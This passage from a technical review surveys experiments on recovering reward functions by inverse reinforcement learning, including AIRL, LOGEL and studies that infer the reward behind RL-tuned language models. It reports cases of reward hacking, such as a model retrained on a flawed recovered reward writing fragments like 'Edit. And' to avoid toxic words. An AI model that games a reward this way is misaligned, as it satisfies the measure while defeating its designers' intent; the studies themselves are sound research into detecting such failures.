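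Averaging five reward networks removed these failures, because false high values in one network tend to shrink in the average. Every new agent then did at least as well as the agent that had trained alongside its reward. Averaging barely changed the first agents' own scores, so an experimenter who looked only at those scores would have missed the failures and the benefit of averaging.

A learned reward can move further from the true reward without making retrained agents worse. On a simpler 10 by 10 grid, the EPIC distance between the two rewards began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but agents retrained on the learned reward did no worse. Joint training does not always lead to failure, either. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Ni and colleagues in which agents retrained on a reward learned from demonstrations matched the original.

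The length of retraining also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new agents, with different seeds, on proxy rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. These agents came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when agents trained for many more steps than the method had used during the repair. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps. This is sensible for getting a good agent, but a test of that length could miss reward errors that agents would exploit only after longer training.

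### Repairing the reward and speeding up training

Sapora and colleagues made three main changes to how they recover a reward. They kept the trajectories of all earlier versions of the agent so that the reward network would not forget old mistakes. They trained five reward networks against five different agents and averaged the networks' outputs. They also reset the agents to random networks from time to time, which exposed the reward networks to the behaviour of untrained agents again.

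They then measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in the states that the agents visited. All the versions in this table used five agents:

| Version | Correlation with the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 0.14 |
| Standard method with stored trajectories | 0.43 |
| Standard method with resets | 0.63 |
| Full method without resets | 0.25 |
| Full method | 0.67 |

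Resets made the largest difference, which fits the explanation that the reward had stopped covering beginners' mistakes. Using one agent instead of five lowered the full method's correlation from 0.67 to 0.41. A larger reward network lowered the standard method's correlation to −0.02. New agents trained on the full method's reward eventually did much better than those trained on the standard method's reward.

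Training was still slow on Walker and Ant, so Sapora and colleagues added a potential shaping term. Such a term cannot change which policy is best. If retraining fails without shaping but succeeds with it, the first attempt failed because the reward was hard to learn from, not because it favoured the wrong policy.

The shaping term came from an evolutionary search. In each generation, the search creates 64 variants of a potential function, trains a new agent with each, and measures how quickly the agent's score on the recovered reward rises. It then moves the potential towards the variants that did best. The full search took 300 generations, or 19,200 training runs, although for Hopper and Walker each run covered only the first 20% of normal training.

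Agents trained with the evolved term matched or exceeded the original policy's performance on Hopper and Humanoid. On Ant, they scored thousands of points more than agents trained on the standard method's reward. A simpler choice would be to use the original policy's estimated value function as the potential. An exact value function would in theory let an agent choose well by looking only one step ahead, but the estimated one helped only on Ant and hindered training on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues think this is because such estimates are accurate only in states that skilled agents visit.

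They acknowledge that the search would usually use more resources than it saves if run in the real world, and recommend it when a simulator that needs little compute is available. Because the search chooses the shaping term specifically to make retraining succeed, passing a round-trip test shows that the reward and the term work together, but not that the reward would have been enough by itself.

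### Rewards that survive a change of environment

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, is meant to recover rewards that still work when the dynamics change. It works like GAIL, but its network has a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the original policy, and π is the agent's current policy. When the agent matches the original, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f then equals log π and still contains information. The term h is meant to absorb any shaping, so that g can be used as the reward in a new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

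They first tested this in random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The version with g(s) recovered the true reward up to a constant, and agents trained on it did as well as possible after the transition probabilities changed. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method recovered a shaped reward, and agents trained on it did only slightly better than random in the changed world.

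The second test was a maze in which the agent had to go around the left side of a wall during reward learning and the right side during retraining. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led new agents to the goal. The rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

In the third test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of Ant's front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

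| How the agent was produced | Score on the disabled Ant |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on a state-only reward from an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Reusing a policy learned by GAIL | −58.8 |

The AIRL agents learned to turn round and crawl with their back legs, which nobody had shown them. This is strong evidence that the recovered reward captured the goal of moving forwards. Yet they achieved only 41% of the score of agents trained on the true reward, so Fu and colleagues' description of the transfer results as optimal or near-optimal is too generous here. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the recovered reward and how much from training.

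Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticises AIRL for needing different settings for different purposes. A reward that depends on actions reproduces the original behaviour well but fails on retraining, while a state-only reward transfers but imitates less well. In Fu and colleagues' own results on Half-Cheetah, in an unchanged environment, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the original behaviour.

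Arnob tried to get good imitation and good transfer from one configuration by using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with an entropy bonus. Arnob presents the retraining results as a success, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this work among several in which transfer remained poor. They blame the bonus. If the original policy is optimal without it, they show that AIRL with SAC recovers

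r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)]

where r is the true reward, f is an unknown function of the state, and α is the size of the bonus. The last term depends on the policy and therefore on the environment that shaped it. It is zero for a policy that always picks the same one of finitely many actions, so the damage depends on how random the trained policy is.

Zhang and colleagues also found a gap in the original theory. Fu and colleagues require nearly the same chains of links between states as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, but they also count two states as linked if a single action can lead to either at random. In the counterexample, one state leads at random to itself or to one of two dead ends. This satisfies Fu and colleagues' requirement, but a random move constrains only the average of f over its possible outcomes, so unwanted shaping can remain.

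Their replacement, a condition on the rank of the transition matrix, cannot be sufficient either. If each state has only one available action, the condition can hold, but every reward fits the only possible policy. The experiments therefore support AIRL better than either version of the theory does outside deterministic worlds.

Sapora and colleagues also tested their repaired rewards in changed environments. In one test, the simulator replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. In another, the robots had different limb lengths and joint ranges. The inverse method had no access to these environments, but agents retrained in them with the evolved shaping term did better than agents that copied the original agent's actions and agents trained on the same reward without the shaping term.

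### Retraining with a different algorithm

Zhang and colleagues suggest recovering the reward with PPO, which avoids the extra term, and then training the new agent with SAC, which explores more and reuses its data. They tested this on three pairs of mazes and on Ant. Changing both the algorithm and the environment makes a pass more impressive than in the other versions, but it would also make a failure harder to diagnose.

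The loop-free method of Chen and colleagues returns a reward without training an agent on it, so retraining is the natural way to check the result. They took recorded trajectories from public datasets and trained new agents with SAC. In PointMaze, where the agent steers a point to a target, success varied greatly with the size of the maze:

| Maze | Success rate after retraining | Correlation with the true reward |
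| --- | --- | --- |
| Small (U-shaped) | 98% | 0.83 |
| Medium | 39% | 0.76 |
| Large | 31% | 0.84 |

The reward recovered for the large maze had the highest correlation with the true reward, but agents trained on it had the lowest success rate. Small errors in the reward may add up over a long route, or SAC may not have explored far enough to find the target. Training agents on the true reward for the same number of steps would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes only other inverse methods.

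The result in the small maze also depended heavily on the margin by which the Q-network's values for recorded actions must exceed its values for slightly altered ones. Halving the margin lowered success from 98% to 57%, and doubling it lowered success to 61%.

In Franka Kitchen, a simulated robot arm has four subtasks, and the score is the average number it completes. The method learned from only 19 recorded trajectories, and the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward, the lowest of the six main tasks. The method was still the best or nearly the best in most comparisons across the mazes and the kitchen.

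Chen and colleagues also ran a test on three simulated robots whose original policies came from SAC, the same algorithm that they use for retraining. They tried two reference policies, a uniform one that chooses all actions equally often and a Gaussian one that favours some actions in each state. The table gives average returns and standard deviations:

| Robot | Original policy | Recovered with uniform reference | Recovered with Gaussian reference |
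| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 316 ± 1 | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 |
| Walker2d | 5,861 ± 74 | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 |
| Hopper | 4,098 ± 248 | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 |

With the better reference policy for each robot, agents trained on the recovered rewards achieved between 84% and 94% of the original return. The remaining gap was smaller than the original's standard deviation only on Hopper. Even there, the standard deviation may not show how much new agents trained on the true reward would vary, because the original figures come from agents trained before the experiment.

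On two harder tasks, Chen and colleagues used each recovered reward to classify trajectories as good or bad instead of retraining an agent. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Adroit Hand Pen, a robot hand manipulates a pen. There were equal numbers of good and bad trajectories, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One competing method was right only 42.7% of the time on Push-T, although its reward had a correlation of 0.45 with the true one. Classification is an easier test than retraining because the reward only has to separate recorded trajectories, whereas an agent in training can find high-scoring behaviour that appears in neither group.

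## Experiments that watch the agent while it is still learning

An agent's developer may have saved copies of its policy during training. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring the reward from such a sequence instead of from the finished policy. They reasoned that a learner makes mistakes and then corrects them, which shows an observer what to avoid as well as what to do. The finished delivery robot always takes the detour, so we can infer only that the puddle penalty exceeds 1.5. A half-trained robot still sometimes drives through puddles, and how quickly it stops doing so depends on the size of the penalty.

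### From parameter updates to reward weights

A policy network has parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that determine its action probabilities. (Engineers often call these weights too, but here "weights" always means the numbers in the reward.) The policy's value is w·μ(θ), so its gradient, the direction in which the value rises fastest, is J(θ)w. The matrix J(θ) has a row for each parameter and a column for each feature, and each entry gives the change in a feature's expected total when one parameter rises slightly. J does not depend on the reward, so an observer who has the policy and the environment can compute it. If the agent learns by plain gradient steps with learning rate η, then

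θ_{t+1} − θ_t = η J(θ_t) w

Only w is unknown, and the equation is linear in it. Writing Δ_t for the left-hand side, the least-squares estimate from several updates is

ŵ = (Σ η_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ Σ η_t J_tᵀΔ_t

Suppose the delivery robot trains on two maps, with one trip on each per update. It has one parameter for each map, the log-odds of taking the longer route. On the first map, the detour adds 3 steps and avoids 2 puddles. On the second, going round the only puddle adds 8 steps. Both parameters start at zero, so the robot is equally likely to take either route, and a small increase in a parameter raises the matching probability by 0.25 times as much. The rows of J are therefore 0.25 × (3, −2) = (0.75, −0.5) and 0.25 × (8, −1) = (2, −0.25).

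With original weights of −1 and −10 and η = 0.1, the first update raises the parameters by 0.425 and 0.05. Dividing by 0.1 gives the observer two equations:

0.75w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 4.25

2w₁ − 0.25w₂ = 0.5

The only solution is w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −10. One update determines both weights, including their scale, which we could not recover from the finished policy without knowing the temperature. Recovering the scale from the update requires knowing the learning rate η. If η is unknown, doubling the weights and halving η gives the same update, so we can recover only the ratio w₂/w₁ = 10.

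If the robot trains only on the first map, the observer has one equation, 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 17. A reward of +3 per step and −4 per puddle satisfies it as well as the true weights do. Further updates don't help, because J is always a multiple of (3, −2) on that map. The observer also can't detect potential shaping, because it has no effect on the gradient.

### Recovering weights with and without the parameters

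Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, turned this idea into an algorithm called LOGEL. In the simpler version, the observer has the parameters and learning rates but must estimate J from n trajectories of each policy. For d parameters, k weights and m updates, they prove that the error in the recovered weights is, with high probability, at most of the order of

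(M/ℓ) · √(dk log(2/δ)/2n) · (√(log(dk)/m) + √(dk))

Here M limits the size of J, δ sets how often the bound may fail, and ℓ is a lower limit on how well the updates separate the features. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, ℓ is small and the bound is loose.

Adding trajectories lowers the bound more than adding updates. With dk = 10 and ℓ held fixed, going from 1 update to 10 lowers the bound by 22%, while collecting ten times as many trajectories lowers it by 68%. The last term does not shrink as m grows. Ramponi and colleagues attribute it to a bias from errors in the estimated J, which only better estimates of J can remove.

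They tested this version on a grid with five areas, whose weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. One update was enough to recover the weights when the observer had many trajectories. With only 5 trajectories per policy, using several updates compensated for the noise. The bias had no visible effect, but they normalised the true and recovered weights before comparing them. Errors in J tend to shrink least-squares estimates, so normalising may have hidden some of the bias.

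In the full version of LOGEL, the observer has only trajectories. The algorithm first fits a policy to each batch by behavioural cloning, choosing the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. It then uses the differences between successive fits in place of the learner's actual updates. Since the learning rates are also unknown, it alternates between solving for the reward weights and the learning rates until both stop changing.

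An additional test in simulated traffic allows a direct comparison of weights. A car had to enter a road with higher priority, and the observer saw ten updates of its policy:

| | Crash | Time | Jerk | Harsh slowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 0.9980 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Recovered weights | 0.9424 | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0001 |

Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.999. But a crash counts as much as about 590 time steps under the original weights and about 24 under the recovered ones. A car trained on the recovered reward might therefore take risks at a busy junction that the original car would not. The test was hard for LOGEL because the car followed adjustable rules that have no gradient, and the observer had to approximate them with a linear policy.

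### Retraining on rewards inferred from learners

The baseline in these experiments is the method of Jacq and colleagues, which assumes a different kind of learner. At each update, their learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the soft Q-function of its previous policy and λ is the temperature. From two successive policies π₁ and π₂, the observer can then compute

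r̄(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + λγE[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))]

The KL term measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the next state. The result equals the true reward up to shaping. Once the learner stops changing, the KL term is zero and only λ log π remains, a reward that contains no information beyond the policy itself.

In a small grid world, the learner's first policy was random and scored −19.7, and its second scored 0.72. When the observer knew both policies exactly, an agent trained on the reward computed from them scored 5.68, the highest possible score. When the observer had only 1,000 recorded actions per policy, agents trained on the computed reward still beat three of four types of learner. They did worse than the Q-learning learner, averaging 3.65 against its 3.99.

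Jacq and colleagues then tested simulated robots trained with PPO, scaling scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Agents trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher (a robot arm), 1.40 on Half-Cheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. These agents started as copies of the learner's last observed policy, which is easier than training from scratch. The learner had also stopped training early, which left room for improvement. The researchers suspect that the Hopper robot fell so often early in training that their method wrongly treated lying on the ground as a goal.

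Ramponi and colleagues ran a stricter test on Reacher and Hopper, in which new agents started from the learner's initial policy. LOGEL found a useful reward for both robots, although agents learned more slowly from it on Reacher. The baseline failed again on Hopper. T-REX, used here to fit a reward that ranks later trajectories above earlier ones, worked on Hopper but not on Reacher. LOGEL had an advantage on Hopper because its reward used only two hand-picked features, the distance moved and the squared size of the action. The other two methods used neural networks that had to learn relevant features from the data.

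In the five-area grid, LOGEL also worked on learners that used Q-learning and two other methods that do not follow the policy gradient. The baseline failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the other learners. The paper describes LOGEL's result as recovering the weights, but the plots show the true return of policies optimised for the recovered rewards, so they are evidence about behaviour rather than the weights.

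### Copying a policy that keeps changing

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. The learner updates its policy after every trajectory, so the observer sees only one trajectory from each policy. The method therefore treats 15 consecutive trajectories as if they came from a single policy and fits one copy of the policy to them. Each copy starts from the previous one's parameters. The reward network then learns values that explain how the parameters change from one copy to the next. The method uses only the last layer of each copy, because many different settings of a whole network can produce the same behaviour.

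A bigger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the copying error:

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T their length, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and ε the largest change in action probabilities between consecutive policies. The middle term falls as B grows, and the other two rise. The experiment used γ = 0.999 and B = 15, which makes the first term about 56,000ε. The error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. At that rate, 5,000 updates could shift an action's probability by at most 9 percentage points, which is too little to learn a route, so the bound does not explain why the method worked.

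The experiment used a 7-by-7 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and could move right, left or down. The goal in the bottom right corner was worth 20, and the other squares between −5 and −2. The observer saw 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps each, which made 333 bundles. The recovered reward picked out the goal and the squares on the best path, and a new policy trained on it followed the same optimal path as the original. The researchers also varied the network that they used for the copies:

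| Policy | Average true return |
| --- | --- |
| Original, trained on the true reward (2 layers, 16 hidden nodes) | 57.461 ± 4.199 |
| Retrained; copies with the original's structure | 57.840 ± 0.946 |
| Retrained; same structure, every other step skipped | 54.551 ± 1.777 |
| Retrained; copies with 8 hidden nodes | 57.923 ± 1.248 |
| Retrained; copies with 24 hidden nodes | 57.912 ± 1.262 |
| Retrained; copies with 32 hidden nodes | 46.855 ± 3.865 |
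| Retrained; copies with 3 layers | 52.190 ± 3.037 |
| Retrained; copies with 5 layers | 54.934 ± 1.304 |

The returns are above 20, presumably because the agent collects the goal's reward on every step it spends there. The shortest route takes 12 moves, so the most it can earn in 15 steps is 4 × 20 − 11 × 2 = 58. Three of the retrained policies come very close to that. The proof assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, which is not true of successive policies in training. The row with skipped steps tests this assumption.

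Retraining in the same grid reveals little about squares the learner seldom visits. When the researchers trained the reward network ten times, its estimates varied most in those squares, such as the bottom left corner. Still, the rough shape of the reward was already visible after the first 50 bundles, or 15% of training.

The learner's update rule, as written in the paper, credits each action only with the reward of the next square, whereas standard REINFORCE credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Applied to a standard learner, the method would probably mix future rewards into its estimates, making squares near the goal look valuable in themselves.

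### What the training history adds

On the delivery robot's first map, the first update raises the log-odds of the detour by 0.425 if the puddle penalty is 10, but by only 0.025 if it is 2, even though the robots behave identically once trained. Updates can therefore reveal a weight that no longer affects the agent's choices.

Updates provide less evidence about the reward weights as training succeeds. Once the robot takes the detour 99.9% of the time, an update with the true weights moves the log-odds by 0.0017, which a little noise can hide. Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two model families through 960 steps of reinforcement learning and found that most of the parameter change happened in the first 200 to 400. A developer who keeps only late checkpoints may have discarded the most useful ones. The very first updates can be too noisy, though, and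 both robot studies skipped at least the first ten.

Imperfect policies give information about the reward even without a record of the updates between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites a result that data from suboptimal agents shrink the set of rewards consistent with their behavior. It also gives conditions under which an observer who never sees an optimal agent can recover the set of rewards that an optimal agent's data would leave.

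### Plain gradient steps and modern training

Few developers now train with plain gradient steps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, uses a typical setup, the AdamW optimiser with gradients clipped to a length of 1. Optimisers of the Adam family divide each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the first update moves every parameter by about the same amount. Both of the robot's parameters would rise by 0.1, and an observer who assumed plain steps would recover −1.54 per puddle and +0.31 per step, which has the wrong sign.

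Other changes do less damage. Clipping the length of the gradient shrinks the whole update, so the observer would get −0.23 and −2.34, which are in the correct ratio. LOGEL would treat this as a smaller learning rate. Momentum mixes earlier gradients into each update, but the update is still linear in w, so an observer who knows the mixing rate can combine the earlier J matrices in the same proportions. Even Adam's updates can be reversed if the developer saved the optimiser's running averages with every checkpoint. PPO's updates are harder to reverse because PPO leaves some actions out of the gradient once their probabilities have changed enough, which can alter the update's direction. LOGEL's results on Reacher and Hopper suggest that an observer can still recover a useful reward, but they don't show that its weights would be accurate.

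The training objective can also differ from the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists how common algorithms weight the prompts given to a language model. GRPO multiplies a prompt's contribution by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on it. The factor is 10 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and 2 for one that it solves half the time. An observer who overlooked this would conclude that the designer assigned five times as much reward to solving the harder prompt.

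LOGEL also needs the right list of features. If one is missing, least squares assigns its effect to whichever listed features change along with it. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) uses no features. Its observer reconstructs the learners' objective from their noisy gradients. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) obtains the gradients by dividing each parameter change by the step size. The output estimates how good each parameter setting is, which is less specific than a reward for each situation.

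Recent work on language models has also used training histories, though not to recover a reward. Sheng and colleagues stored a model's answers from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the baseline policy to imitate each batch in order, without using rewards. The copy's accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 1 percentage point of the original's on average throughout training. This suggests that the cloning stage of LOGEL could work on large models, although a copy with similar accuracy may have different parameters. When they instead replayed the original reinforcement learning updates on the stored answers, small differences between the copy and the original grew, and accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 100. LOGEL fits each policy afresh, so its errors should not build up like this, but it also computes gradients from an imperfect copy.

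Comparing parameter changes directly cannot replace computing J. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes two training runs of a chess-playing language model that used the same reward but started from different checkpoints and reasoned in different formats. The cosine similarity between their parameter changes was only 0.034.

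## Experiments on language models trained with a known reward

People who want to recover a language model's reward seldom have its training history, but they often have both the baseline model and the finished one. Several groups have produced the finished model themselves, so that they know its reward, by choosing a reward model and training the baseline on it with reinforcement learning. They collect both models' answers to the same prompts, fit a new reward that scores the finished model's answers above the baseline's, and compare it with the reward used in training.

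### What two models reveal about a reward

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the baseline, which helps to keep the model's language natural. Let π₀(y|x) be the baseline's probability of answering prompt x with y, and π(y|x) the tuned model's. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

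π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this for R and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and a model that reaches it satisfies

R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

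Beigi and colleagues build their method on the identity that an answer's reward equals β times the log of a probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the answer's probability after training divided by its probability under the baseline, the model before training. The identity is the one-step version of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for entropy-regularised agents, with the baseline replacing the uniformly random policy.

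Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a polite one and a rude one. The baseline gives the polite answer 10% of the time, and training raises this to 40%. The log-ratio is log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for the polite answer and log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for the rude one, so the reward favours politeness by 1.79β. The tuned model still gives the rude answer 60% of the time, so an observer without the baseline would probably conclude that the reward favours rudeness.

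*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of training as redistributing probability within the baseline's distribution. The formula for π* multiplies each of the baseline's probabilities by a factor. An answer that the baseline never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, and comparing the two models gives no information about that reward.

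They also do not determine β log Z(x), the term that depends only on the prompt. If the designer added 100 to the reward of every answer to a cooking question, both models would stay the same. An observer can therefore calculate the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but cannot compare answers to different prompts without a further assumption. If β is unknown, the observer can recover these differences only up to a scale factor.

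Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can compute the log-ratio without any fitting, by summing it over the answer's tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. But any two models have a log-ratio, even if nobody trained the second one on a reward, and the identity is exact only if training reached the best policy. The log-ratio is also hard to inspect because it consists of two entire networks. The researchers therefore fit a separate reward to sampled answers.

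Even a perfect reward can have mediocre accuracy on such samples. Suppose we draw one answer from each model in the example and guess that the one with the higher true reward came from the tuned model, tossing a coin if the answers are the same. We will be right only 65% of the time, because the two models often give the same answer and the baseline's answer is sometimes the polite one. To judge a recovered reward's accuracy on pairs, we need to know the true reward's accuracy on the same pairs.

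### Pairs sorted by toxicity

Joselowitz and colleagues used their toxicity classifier to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the 2025 version of their study, they fitted the linear reward with a maximum-margin method, which pushes the scores of non-toxic texts above those of toxic ones and penalises pairs in the wrong order more heavily.

The first experiment used sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}". The true reward was about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus a little random noise. After training, the model produced 499 non-toxic adjectives, one unknown word and no toxic adjectives. The recovered reward had a Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the true reward. If the comparison included the noise, even a reward that separated the two groups perfectly would have scored only about 0.5.

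In the main experiment, the paper reports accuracies of 84% for the 70M model's recovered reward and 89% for the 410M model's. The appendix gives lower figures for the 500 test texts, half of which were toxic. The 70M model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic texts but only 50% of the toxic ones, an average of 74.6%. The 410M model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic texts and 95.2% of the toxic ones, an average of 84.6%.

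It is unclear how much of this information came from the policy. The method ranks a non-toxic text from the tuned model above a toxic text from the baseline, so the texts must already be sorted by toxicity. One could fit a toxicity detector to texts sorted this way without any tuned model. Joselowitz and colleagues found that both recovered rewards matched the toxicity labels better than the true reward did, as we would expect if much of the information came from the labels.

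The mistakes also suggest that the recovered reward is not a faithful copy of the true one. The 410M model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward on 72.0% of the test texts, and on another 14.6% it was right where the true reward was wrong. Given the recovered reward's accuracy of 84.6%, this means that the true reward misjudged 83 of the 500 texts and the recovered reward repeated only 10 of those mistakes, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated most of them.

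The labels directed the method to differences in toxicity, but the policy still had to supply texts that differed in toxicity. In some runs, reinforcement learning hardly changed how toxic the model was, and the rewards recovered from these runs were almost useless. The reward from the 70M model classified every test text as non-toxic, and the reward from the 410M model caught only 18.4% of the toxic ones. If training had also made the answers shorter, sorting by toxicity could have hidden that change. Fitting the same reward to unsorted pairs would be a good control.

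Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the baselines on the recovered rewards. The table shows the probability of a toxic answer on RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of naturally occurring prompts:

| Model | 70M | 410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 22.16 ± 1.16% |
| Retrained on a good recovered reward | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 22.29 ± 0.55% |
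| Retrained on a poor recovered reward | 16.51 ± 3.24% | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

The 70M model's result is more informative than the 410M model's. Training the 70M model on either the true reward or the recovered one nearly halved toxicity, while training it on a poor reward made it worse than the baseline. The true reward lowered the 410M model's toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so almost any harmless reward would have come close to matching it. The poor rewards came from runs that had barely changed the model. Even an accurate recovery from such a run would be nearly uninformative, so the original training may have caused the failure rather than the inverse method.

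The study also shows that similarly accurate rewards can differ widely. The researchers fitted a reward for 60 epochs (passes of training) and kept the version from each. For the 70M model, eight of these rewards had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.80. Some of the eight gave toxic texts large penalties, while others gave non-toxic texts large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it could reflect different human preferences. But the model was trained with a reward from a single fixed classifier, so the differences must come from the fitting.

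In their hand-edited texts, the 70M model's recovered reward also responded far more to harmless rewording than to an insult. Removing an insult from the end of one sentence raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but the recovered reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. Rewording a polite paragraph without changing its meaning left the true reward nearly the same, at 5.21 and 5.28, but lowered the recovered reward from 14.29 to 6.62. Test-set accuracy may not show this flaw, but a model trained on the recovered reward could exploit it.

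### A distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues avoid sorting by toxicity. For each prompt, they count the tuned model's answer as the preferred one, whatever it contains. They worked with models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters and answers of about 20 tokens. The reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of a fixed model's internal representation over the answer o. The probability that the tuned model's answer o⁺ beats the baseline's answer o⁻ is

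P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

with a fixed α. They start from a normal prior centred on zero and compute an approximate posterior, a normal distribution in which every weight varies independently. They split the data into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

They measure the spread of the posterior by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 with one round and −897 with five. If each of the 2,048 coordinates in the model's internal representation has its own weight, the typical variance fell by only 29% and the typical standard deviation by 16%, although they call the drop in the log-determinant dramatic.

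Comparing log-determinants across models of different sizes is also misleading. Bou and colleagues take the lower log-determinant for Llama-3.1-8B, −1,285, as a sign that larger models make the reward more identifiable. But that model has 4,096 reward weights, so the average is −0.31 per weight, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. If both started from the same prior, the larger model's weights are less certain on average.

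A narrower posterior may be no more accurate, because the approximation treats the weights as independent and so misses the ambiguity that correlated features cause. Suppose politeness and length always rise together by the same amount, so that the data determine only the sum of their weights. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a precision of 100 from the data on their sum, the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, but the independent approximation gives 0.10. More data will keep shrinking the approximate standard deviation, even though they can't determine how the sum is split between the two weights.

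The accuracy figures support this caution. Accuracy on pairs was 0.760 after one round and 0.752 after five. On single texts, the AUROC, the chance that a random non-toxic text scores above a random toxic one, rose modestly from 0.795 to 0.832.

Retraining showed a bigger difference. Bou and colleagues trained the baseline on the average reward from each round's posterior. With the reward from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", a clear case of reward hacking that accuracy on pairs would not have revealed. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent answers, and toxicity fell about as far as it did with the true classifier.

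Neither of the models that supplied the data normally wrote such fragments, so the first round's reward probably had to extrapolate to them. The data added in later rounds narrowed the posterior but also changed the average weights, so we can't tell whether the narrowing itself prevented the hacking. Retraining on an ordinary single estimate fitted to all the data at once would help separate the two explanations.

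The posterior helped find suspicious inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected answers. The variance of the recovered reward identified them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score.

They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and an answer's distance from the training data, and conclude that the variance shows where the method is unreliable. But the variance of a weighted sum grows by definition with the squared size of the features, so a strong correlation with distance largely follows from the formula and would appear even if the average weights were wrong.

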